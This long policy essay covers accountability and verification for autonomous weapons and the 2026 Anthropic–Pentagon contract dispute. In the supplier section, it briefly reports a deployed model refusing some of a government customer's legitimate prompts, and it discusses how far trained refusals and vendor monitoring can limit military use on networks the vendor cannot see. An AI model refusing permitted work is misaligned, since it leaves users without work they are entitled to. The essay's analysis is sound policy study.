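The state must make full reparation when its armed forces violate humanitarian law, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. It could not avoid this duty by saying that the drone chose the target, because the drone belonged to its army. But if the army took every feasible precaution and the operator reasonably believed that no ambulance was there, the strike may have been a lawful mistake, in which case the state would owe the families nothing. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) calls this a "built-in accountability gap" in the law of armed conflict, one that exists regardless of the weapon used.

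Even when a state owes reparation, usually no court can make it pay. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form, and the United States, Russia and China give no general consent to its jurisdiction. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the court. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction, then agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault.

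### A culprit without control

If a person had to approve each target, every strike would have a named person who approved it. Sparrow agrees that this would help close the gap for a while, although he expects faster fighting to push people out of the decision. He also points out that a pilot may fire because software has marked an aircraft as hostile. Someone still has to answer for that label, even though the pilot decided to fire.

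In practice, people often blame the system's operator, even one who barely controlled it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology by taking the blame.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and chose to keep the reactor running.

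In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her as a person, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, before investigators had reported on the software, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the safety driver. The driver may have deserved some of the blame, because there were concerns that they had been looking at a phone. But relying on a safety driver was a poor safeguard, since people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine that has been doing the work.

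Elish does not think operators are always blamed for a machine's failure. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time months of inquiries had identified the manufacturer's error. Blame is more likely to be misplaced straight after a widely reported accident.

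Now suppose the drone has a working link and a strict human-in-the-loop rule applies. The operator's screen shows a blurred outline, the label "troop carrier" and a score of 94%, and the vehicle will reach tree cover in ten seconds. The operator approves the strike, and the ambulance crew die as before. The army has complied with the rule, and investigators can identify a person to blame. But the operator had no real control over the outcome, because they could not have recognised the ambulance from that image in ten seconds.

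Elish writes about public blame for civilian accidents. Armed forces may treat their own operators differently, and in the best-documented American cases they have been lenient.

### Kunduz, Kabul and Minab

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. According to US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the hospital's correct location was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew did not have ready access to it. They began firing at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff started calling American officials at 2:19, and the attack stopped at 2:38. The investigators counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later reported 42.

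The inquiry identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might call for discipline. Commanders suspended or removed people from command, issued reprimands and ordered retraining. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict. He did not conclude that they had committed a war crime, because according to CENTCOM (2016) that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". On that view, a reckless attack would not normally be a war crime.

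No one faced criminal charges, according to DW's *US military* (2016), though a reprimand can end an officer's career. The military made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike on a white Toyota in Kabul killed ten civilians: Zemerai Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, including seven children. A suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops at the airport three days earlier, and the drone team believed the car was about to be used in another attack there. An Air Force general found confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for an existing belief) and communication failures. He found no misconduct or negligence (Baldor, 2021, *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*) and concluded that the strike had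 not violated the laws of war (Anchorage Daily News, 2021, *Pentagon won’t punish any troops over errant drone strike in Kabul*).

The Pentagon disciplined nobody. Two senior commanders reviewed the findings and recommended no punishment, and the defense secretary agreed. More than three months after the strike, the United States was still arranging compensation.

People chose the target in both strikes. The Kabul case therefore weakens the idea that keeping a human in the decision ensures that someone answers for it. It does not refute Sparrow, who asks whether anyone could fairly be held responsible, not whether anyone is. But the families in Kabul got no more individual accountability than the ambulance crew's families would.

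The February 2026 strike on a school in Minab is a later test. By 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*). In July, members of Congress were demanding the findings of the full investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the investigation was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. It is unclear whether the military has disciplined anyone.

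If many people each made a small mistake over several years, it may be hard to find one who deserves serious punishment. Even so, Minab looks worse than Kabul in one respect. If the military ignored warnings to re-verify old intelligence, as CNN's sources said, someone may have accepted a known risk, which is closer to recklessness than an honest misreading of a video feed. Human Rights Watch rejects the idea of a "blameless mistake" and argues that the military broke the laws of war, even if nobody meant to hit a school, because it did not do everything feasible to spare civilians.

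Commanders can influence whether anyone investigates who is responsible for an unlawful strike. Drawing on research into military investigations, Just Security reports that informal signals from senior leaders can shape an inquiry's scope and outcome. A retired service member told the researchers that the command environment affects what a commander considers worth investigating.

### Proposed repairs

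Crootof would fill the gap with "war torts", a body of international law for compensating civilians harmed in war. An earlier version covered serious violations by autonomous weapons and made the state strictly liable, so it would have to pay even if no one had been careless. The reasoning, similar to that behind the law on defective products, is that victims can rarely prove which engineer or officer made the mistake, while the state chose to use a dangerous machine and can afford to pay. The later version also covers lawful but unintended harm.

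Strict liability would help most when nobody could have foreseen the mistake, because that is when current law gives victims least. If the drone had struck a civilian ambulance, the victims' families would be entitled to compensation without proving what the operator knew. Governments might also pay more readily if paying did not amount to admitting a crime. The Iran Air settlement and the payments after Kunduz suggest that the United States, at least, is more willing to pay than to accept blame.

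The broader version seems better, since it would be odd to compensate a family only if software rather than a pilot had chosen the target. But it would cost far more, so states would be harder to persuade. Either version needs a tribunal that states accept, and the states with the most autonomous weapons have the least reason to accept one. Compensation would also not fully meet Sparrow's condition, because a government can pay the families without telling them who made the mistake.

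Naming the person who approves each strike is simpler, but by itself it would blame that person for failures they had little control over, as Elish warned. A fairer rule would also name the people who made earlier decisions, such as certifying the seeker, writing the target profile and setting the search area. Each would give the next a signed list of known weaknesses. A tester who knew that the seeker confused ambulances with troop carriers but left this off the list would answer for the strike. If the weakness was on the list and the operator launched beside a hospital anyway, the operator would be responsible. The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn has proposed a related idea, "procurement responsibility", under which the officials who buy a weapon answer for failures they should have foreseen.

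Logs would help establish which of these things happened. But a single-use drone destroys its memory when it explodes, and a jammed one cannot transmit what its sensors recorded. The most dependable records are those made before launch, including the software version, the target profile, the search limits and the warnings the operator read. They would show what people knew, which the law of war crimes depends on, but not why the seeker selected the ambulance. An army that keeps its own logs can also keep them secret, as the unreleased findings on Minab suggest.

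Incident reports could narrow the gap itself, because later commanders would know how a weapon had failed before. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that commanders have reason to know of a crime if they receive information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Before the first ambulance strike, nobody had such information about the seeker. If the army circulates a report and another drone of the same model hits an ambulance a month later, the officer who ordered that launch can no longer say that the mistake was unforeseeable. The repository of failures and near misses in the Senate's draft bill could do this if commanders had to read the entries on a weapon before using it.

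Soldiers might not report near misses if they expect to be punished for them. An army could promise not to discipline people for mistakes they report promptly, unless they acted recklessly or deliberately, and still punish commanders who ignore the reports. The families of the first ambulance crew might then see nobody punished, even if somebody was careless.

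## Whether a violation can be detected

Breaches involving autonomous weapons are hard to notice, and therefore hard to investigate or punish, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can have identical hardware, including the camera, computer and warhead. They differ in their software and in how the crew uses it, and an army can change both after an inspector has left.

Making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch", according to Gubrud and Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for a group of academics who want such a treaty. Inspecting the software would not reliably reveal this change. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann expects armed forces to reject such inspections as far too intrusive, and points out that an army could load a different version soon afterwards.

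A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and mounting points under the wings. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, and Altmann does not expect them to give these up.

### Four kinds of breach

An army might own a weapon that a treaty bans, or use a permitted weapon to attack without anyone's approval. An officer might approve an attack without really checking it. A strike might break humanitarian law even if the weapon was legal and the officer was careful. These violations leave different kinds of evidence, and different people can see each kind.

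An army's own commanders know whether it has a banned type of weapon, but anyone else will find this hard to establish. Gubrud and Altmann expected large-scale testing to reveal such weapons. In a companion text, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argued that national intelligence services should spot any programme big enough to be a strategic threat. That may still be true of exercises with large swarms, but it is less convincing for small drones now that the computer in an apparently autonomous Russian one costs a few hundred dollars.

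An attack without human approval leaves some evidence on the battlefield, such as the drone wreckage in Zaporizhzhia, though most of it ends up in the enemy's hands. Altmann mentions two other signs, which are reactions too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than an army could plausibly have operators to control. Such signs justify an inquiry but do not prove much. Seven weeks after the Zaporizhzhia strike, the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026).

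An approval without a real check leaves no evidence at the strike site, where the damage looks the same whether an officer studied the file for 48 minutes or 20 seconds. Only the officer's own army has the review times, and it may never look at them. The public learned about the 20-second reviews in Gaza because Israeli officers talked to a journalist.

Unlawful strikes are the most visible violations, at least in their effects. Reporters could tell from public sources that the building in Minab was a school. But whether a strike was unlawful often depends on what the attackers knew and what they could have checked, and the attackers hold the records that would show this.

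The table rates roughly how well each group could detect each breach today.

| Breach | Own commanders | Legislature | Enemy | Inspectors | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a banned type | Well | Fairly well, if the army reports honestly | Badly, until they capture one | Badly | Badly |
| Attacking without approval | Well | Badly | Fairly well, from wreckage and radio silence | Badly, without protected records | Badly |
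| Approving without checking | Well, if they measure it | Badly | Not at all | Badly | Only through leaks |
| Striking unlawfully | Fairly well, if they check afterwards | Fairly well, after an inquiry | See the damage but not the decision | See the damage but not the decision | See the damage but not the decision |

This is a problem for supporters of a treaty based on meaningful human control, because the quality of that control is the hardest thing for outsiders to observe.

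### Sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann do not try to prove in advance that a weapon cannot attack by itself. They want states to be able to prove afterwards that a person ordered a particular attack. Suppose an operator approves a strike at 14:03:07 and the drone fires a missile at 14:03:09. Their scheme would work like this:

1. The operator's console records what was on the screen, a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this recording.
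2. Software turns the recording into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the recording would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from the hash.
3. A "glass box" at the console, so called because its hardware and software are public, stores the hash with the time 14:03:07. It then sends both to a second glass box on the drone, which has separately logged the shot at 14:03:09. The order of the times shows that the command could have caused the shot, and the transfer shows that the drone and the console were in contact.
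4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes during regular visits or over a secure channel. They do not see the recordings.
5. Months later, the organisation selects some strikes, either at random or because they look suspicious, and asks the state for the recordings. It computes each hash again. If the new hash matches the old one, nobody has altered the recording since the state lodged the fingerprint.

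Random checks could detect even rare violations. If software alone had chosen the targets in 100 of 10,000 strikes, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Altmann thinks the scheme would be cheap, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks and software for computing hashes is widely used. But the scheme was still a concept when he wrote, and he called for tests in simulations and a systematic study of how states might cheat.

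### What the seal does not prove

The scheme depends on states registering every remotely operated weapon, installing the boxes and admitting inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann assume that states will do this if the inspections reveal little else and do not cost too much.

Even with full cooperation, a hash proves only that nobody changed the recording later, not that the recording was genuine to begin with. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Proving this would still not show that the person made a genuine decision. An operator who presses the button whenever the software draws a box will produce an authentic recording of a human at the controls.

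Their answer is to require that commanders have enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment", and otherwise hold fire. Few approvals based on a Maven target file would meet this standard. The recordings would at least show inspectors what the operator saw and how long the final decision took, which outsiders cannot learn today. But they would begin just before the operator selected the target, so they would miss the earlier staff work that put a house or a name on the list.

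Missing records are a bigger practical problem. Many attack drones destroy themselves on impact, so Altmann proposes that they send their data to the operator's console first. That could work for a drone that loses contact only in the last few hundred metres, because the console would already hold the operator's choice of target. But consoles can be destroyed too. If an honest army loses 2% of its records, 200 of its 10,000 strikes will have none. Another army with the same number of strikes and accidental losses could let software choose 100 targets, delete those records and attribute all 300 missing records to combat. Treating every missing record as a violation would catch that army, but it would also wrongly blame the honest one for 200 violations.

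A state could also leave a strike out of the register, and then no random sample would find it. Inspectors would have to compare the register with reports of attacks, and many of those reports would come from an enemy with a reason to exaggerate.

Secrecy is another problem, because a recording shows how good the sensors are and how crews work, and both may still be useful to an enemy a year later if the war is still going on. The treaty organisation's database would also hold the time of every strike, so an enemy who broke into it could learn how often an army attacks and when it slows down. Gubrud and Altmann say that an intruder would find "only strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes.

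Nothing like this is close to adoption. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS calls for each state to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting possible violations, but does not provide for international inspectors. In November 2026, Russia would not even accept the word "negotiate" in the Review Conference's report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

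Altmann suggests that states could start without a treaty by depositing hashes with an intermediary they trust. This seems the most realistic use of the idea. A government that expects false accusations would have a reason to take part, since it could clear itself by revealing a single record.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Altmann models the treaty organisation on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members declare their production and storage sites, and inspectors visit them. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), inspectors also test samples for traces of chemical agents, officials compare annual declarations with trade and factory records, and lists identify the chemicals that need the closest watch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial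 Superintelligence* (2025) reports that members have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.

The convention also lets any member request a surprise "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no member has ever requested one. The convention's success with declared factories is therefore weak evidence that inspectors could find what a state hides, and concealment is the main worry with autonomous weapons.

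Chemical inspectors can also test for a nerve agent, which is the same molecule in every laboratory, so they do not need to trust the host when they find traces of it. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, nuclear inspectors used a detector that told missile types apart by the neutrons they emitted, with little disruption to the base. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI systems have no equivalent, because no objective measurement reveals a harmful outcome before it happens. That seems right for a drone in a hangar but less so for wreckage, where anyone can check whether an antenna is missing.

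The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls its violation notorious. The convention lacks such a system partly for technical reasons. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a plant that may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. Daley adds that negotiations on inspections also failed over ordinary politics, including disputes about export controls and defensive research. Members are still trying to strengthen the convention. Before its December 2026 session, their working group had five working days left to finish its text, according to CBW Events.

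Drones are easier to count than microbes, but like fermenters, they have both permitted and forbidden uses, in this case depending on how autonomously they operate. There are also far more drones than chemical plants. Ukraine alone built nearly two million in 2024, and many of them could receive new software in the field.

A ban can work without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. For landmines and cluster munitions, a monitor run by non-governmental organisations has in effect become the independent verifier. But an army might give up far more by forgoing a drone that can attack through jamming than it does by forgoing a blinding laser, so its enemies have more reason to suspect it of cheating on a drone ban. Landmine use is also easier to monitor, because a mine is a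 recognisable object, while a drone's wreckage may not show whether a human chose the target.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Governments often refuse inspection even though it could reassure both sides. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation that holds even if neither side plans to cheat. Monitoring that reveals enough to catch a violator may also reveal information that would help an enemy win a war, such as where a base is weak. Accepting inspection may therefore make a state a more tempting target.

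Their model has two thresholds. Let *τ* be the chance that monitoring catches a state that is secretly arming. A deal is possible only if

minimum *τ* needed to deter cheating ≤ maximum *τ* the monitored state can safely allow

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government needs a 60% chance of catching a treaty violation. For battleships, spies alone give it an 80% chance, so the two sides can agree without inspectors. For autonomous drones, spies give it only a 10% chance. Inspectors who read the software at every base would raise this to 70%, but the host believes that any inspection thorough enough to raise it above 40% would show its enemy where to strike. No level of inspection satisfies both sides, even if both would be better off with the treaty.

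An agreement needs more inspection when a state can arm quickly in secret and gain a lot by doing so. States will accept less inspection if inspectors would see other secrets on their way to the weapon. Both problems apply to autonomous drones, since a software update can be quick and the drones are kept on military bases.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several historical arms races. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Broader limits would have required inspections, which Britain opposed because it feared exposing its own weaknesses. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use them to help overthrow his regime. The United States concluded that he was hiding weapons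 and invaded in 2003. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a state's refusal to open its drone bases would be poor evidence that it was cheating.

Coe and Vaynman's model fits sealed records imperfectly. It deals with building weapons, whereas the records concern their use and stay closed until the information has lost some of its military value. That should let a state tolerate more monitoring. But Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring sometimes misses a violation and never raises a false alarm. If an army lost 200 records in a campaign, the missing records would cause many false alarms.

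How much uncertainty to accept is also a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors to verify.

Better technology may not solve the problem of detecting violations. Daley's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI can make it easier both to check an agreement and to spy. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the other side with doubts, so it demands more access. Daley's partial remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that the inspected state can check exactly what the inspectors collected and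 kept. A hash comes close to this ideal, apart from the time stamp.

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 for verifying agreements on AI, including Daley's, concern the training of large models in data centres, which are easy to find and use a lot of power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would gather AI chips in declared sites so that inspectors could watch them. That would not work for chips carried in drones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes inspections of military factories and considers them feasible within two to four years. However, it is mainly about weapons of mass destruction, and it expects secrecy and a lack of political will to be large barriers.

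One technique from this work that might transfer to weapons is a cryptographic proof that a particular AI model produced a particular output, which can be given without revealing the model itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a test in which one such proof took 803 seconds, or about 13 minutes, for a language model with 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow during an attack but fast enough for an investigation a year later, and a drone's recognition software is much smaller than that model. Such a proof could show which version of the software had labelled an ambulance a troop carrier, but not whether the operator had thought about the label.

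### What the Pentagon tells Congress

No international inspectors are expected, so detecting a violation depends mostly on a country's own institutions. In the United States, the Pentagon must send Congress the waiver notices, notices of policy changes and annual report described earlier.

These duties mainly help Congress learn which weapons the army has, and they depend on how the Pentagon classifies each one. If officials approve the hunting drone as an autonomous weapon, it should appear in the annual report. If they call it semi-autonomous, or treat the update that made it autonomous as minor, it needs no senior review or waiver and may never appear in the report. The committees could notice the omission only if they already knew about the drone.

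The public learns much less. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, which could have meant that the military had no new autonomous weapons or that all of them fell under an exemption. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that after the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly refused to say whether any weapon had gone through the process. But one senior official said that reviews had begun and that the details were classified. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had already developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

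Some of this secrecy is reasonable. An enemy who knew which American drones can attack without a radio link would know which ones jamming could stop. But that is not a reason for the Pentagon to withhold yearly totals of weapons reviewed, approved, rejected and waived. An enemy would learn very little from those totals, and outsiders could see whether reviewers ever reject a weapon.

The reports also cover weapons rather than individual attacks, so they cannot show whether an officer's approval was more than a formality. The Senate committee's draft bill would require targeting records, which could help, but the Pentagon itself would hold them.

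Congress could have the Pentagon file a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each record with the Government Accountability Office on the day of the strike. An inquiry into a strike like the one at Minab could then at least tell whether anyone had changed the original file. The auditors would not need to hold any secret video, and because they work for the same government, there would be little fear of helping an enemy.

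Gubrud and Altmann would also legally require soldiers and citizens to report violations. Such reports may do more than any device to expose approvals that are only a formality, because the people who know how carefully someone checked a target are usually those who were present.

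## Limits that AI companies write into contracts

A supplier might also be able to stop a violation, or at least refuse to take part in it. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its language model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government tried to cut the company off from federal work and from every defence contractor, and by October the military had replaced Claude with rival models.

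### What a supplier can enforce

An AI company can write limits into its contract, train its model to refuse certain requests, monitor how customers use the model, and withdraw the service. These methods are most useful when the model runs on computers the company controls, and the company loses most of them on a classified network.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic has delivered Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, it cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Software on the network gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the software cannot block anything.

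| Method | Model on the company's own service | Claude Gov on a military network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Bind the customer | Bind the customer |
| Trained refusals | Work if the model recognises the use | Work if the model recognises the use |
| Monitoring | The company can detect some misuse and sometimes block it | The company sees nothing |
| Withdrawal | The company can close the account | The company can only withhold the next model |

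Refusals persist because they are part of the model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, so they could reject one that refused too much. A model may also be unable to tell what it is being used for. For example, a request to rank the vehicles in an image may not show whether an officer will review the ranking or a drone will act on it.

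Anthropic is left to rely on the contract, and it would learn of a breach only if somebody told it. Asking how the military uses its model can also be risky. An Anthropic executive commented to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about the use of Claude in an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, later cited the comment as one reason to treat Anthropic as a threat, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

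### From negotiation to blacklisting

Claude was already well established in the military when the dispute began. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

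That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the phrase "any lawful use". Liang notes that the order implied the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

Amodei and Michael exchanged draft contract language from December to early March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting on 24 February that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either treat Claude as a danger to national security by designating the company a supply chain risk, or treat it as essential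 by using the Defense Production Act. The Act lets the government direct private industry, and he would use it to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

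Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Within weeks, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures challenged in her court. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied the company a fair process, and misused a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

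The government first argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. It backed away from that claim once the evidence showed that the company has no access to deployed models, but it still worried that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers and end its contracts with Anthropic, so the company could win every claim about punishment and still not get its limits back into any military contract.

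The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

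This reasoning weakens the hope that suppliers can enforce limits through training. Trained refusals are the only technical limit that still works on a classified network, and the court accepted the fear of unwanted refusals as a ground for excluding the supplier.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. At the start of December, one designation had been ruled unlawful, but the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the other.

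### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon mainly argues that the government and the law should decide how the country fights, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case. In a statement on Lin's ruling, the institute objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

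"Veto" seems too strong a word for a refusal to sell. Anthropic could not stop an operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the complaint has some merit while the military depends on a single model, because it cannot replace that model immediately. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles could not wait for an answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

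Anthropic argues that Claude is not reliable enough to use force without a person deciding, and that a mistake could be grave. Amodei wrote that the limits came from knowing how the models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise. This argument would no longer apply if models became reliable enough. On surveillance, the company argues that the law is out of date because agencies can use AI to analyse far more information about Americans than lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the rules. A use can therefore be lawful only because nobody has considered it yet.

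The Pentagon's lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot fully evaluate them, as Fortune (2026) reported. At the appeals court's hearing in May, two judges sympathetic to the government made a similar point, and one called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These statements make it harder for the Pentagon to argue that it already tests its weapons and does not need a supplier's opinion. The opacity that the government cited against Anthropic is also a good reason for Anthropic's limit on weapons, because if the department cannot tell whether a model has been sabotaged, it will also struggle to show that the model can safely choose targets.

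The democratic argument about who should decide is still sound, but it would be more persuasive if elected lawmakers had decided. Congress has not made a general rule about human control of weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

### What "any lawful use" allows

The phrase "any lawful use" does not require a human decision before an attack, because neither humanitarian law nor Directive 3000.09 does. Using the hunting drone from the earlier examples could therefore be lawful.

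OpenAI published part of its contract soon after making its deal. The contract permits all lawful purposes, but bars the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause adds almost nothing to existing rules, although it sounds like Anthropic's limit. It does not apply to a weapon if no rule requires human control over it. The clause would tighten if Congress passed a stricter law and weaken if the Pentagon relaxed its policy.

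In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor on the day he lost the government's business, so his word alone doesn't settle how well the layer works. On a network that OpenAI could not observe, such a layer would face the same difficulty as any trained refusal, because the model may have no information about what happens to its answer.

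Google and xAI, the maker of Grok, also supply the Pentagon. Hegseth's order covers every contract for AI services, so their contracts should include the "any lawful use" language too. If those contracts set no further terms, they don't require a human decision either.

The table shows how four wordings would apply to the hunting drone and to a target list that an officer approves after spending 20 seconds on each name. The last wording is hypothetical.

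| Contract wording | Drone that selects its own targets | List approved in 20 seconds per name |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Allowed if the attacks are lawful | Allowed if the attacks are lawful |
| No directing of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Allowed if no rule requires human control of that drone | Allowed if the attacks are lawful |
| No lethal autonomous warfare | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
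| A person must check each target against a separate source | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Anthropic's limit is stricter than OpenAI's, but it covers who makes the final decision, not how carefully they make it. It did not stop the military from using Claude to suggest and rank targets in Iran, where people approved the strikes.

### The rules for suppliers in NSPM-11

Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, set general policy on the issue in dispute. According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to the government, one clause requires contracts or other means to ensure that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a system in use without federal knowledge and approval.

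An army can reasonably want this, since a crew that relies on software to identify incoming missiles should not lose it because a company has changed its policy. The clause would change little for Claude Gov, since Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed model anyway. It matters more for models that the military accesses through a company's own servers, because the supplier could no longer cut off a customer who breaks the contract. It is less clear whether offering a new version that refuses more requests "degrades" a system. If the government knows about the refusals and approves the new version, the clause should not prevent the change.

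Another clause directs the Pentagon and other agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy. The White House describes these terminations as "for default or for convenience". The government can end a contract for convenience even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, and it normally pays for the work done so far. If the supplier failed to perform, the government can terminate for default. The supplier may then have to cover the extra cost of a replacement, and the default can count against it when it bids for other work.

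Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the clause as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The wording suggests that a single refusal during negotiations would not be enough to show a pattern, though insisting on the same limit in every negotiation might be. Waivers last at most a year, and agencies must report them to the president's science and national security advisers, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

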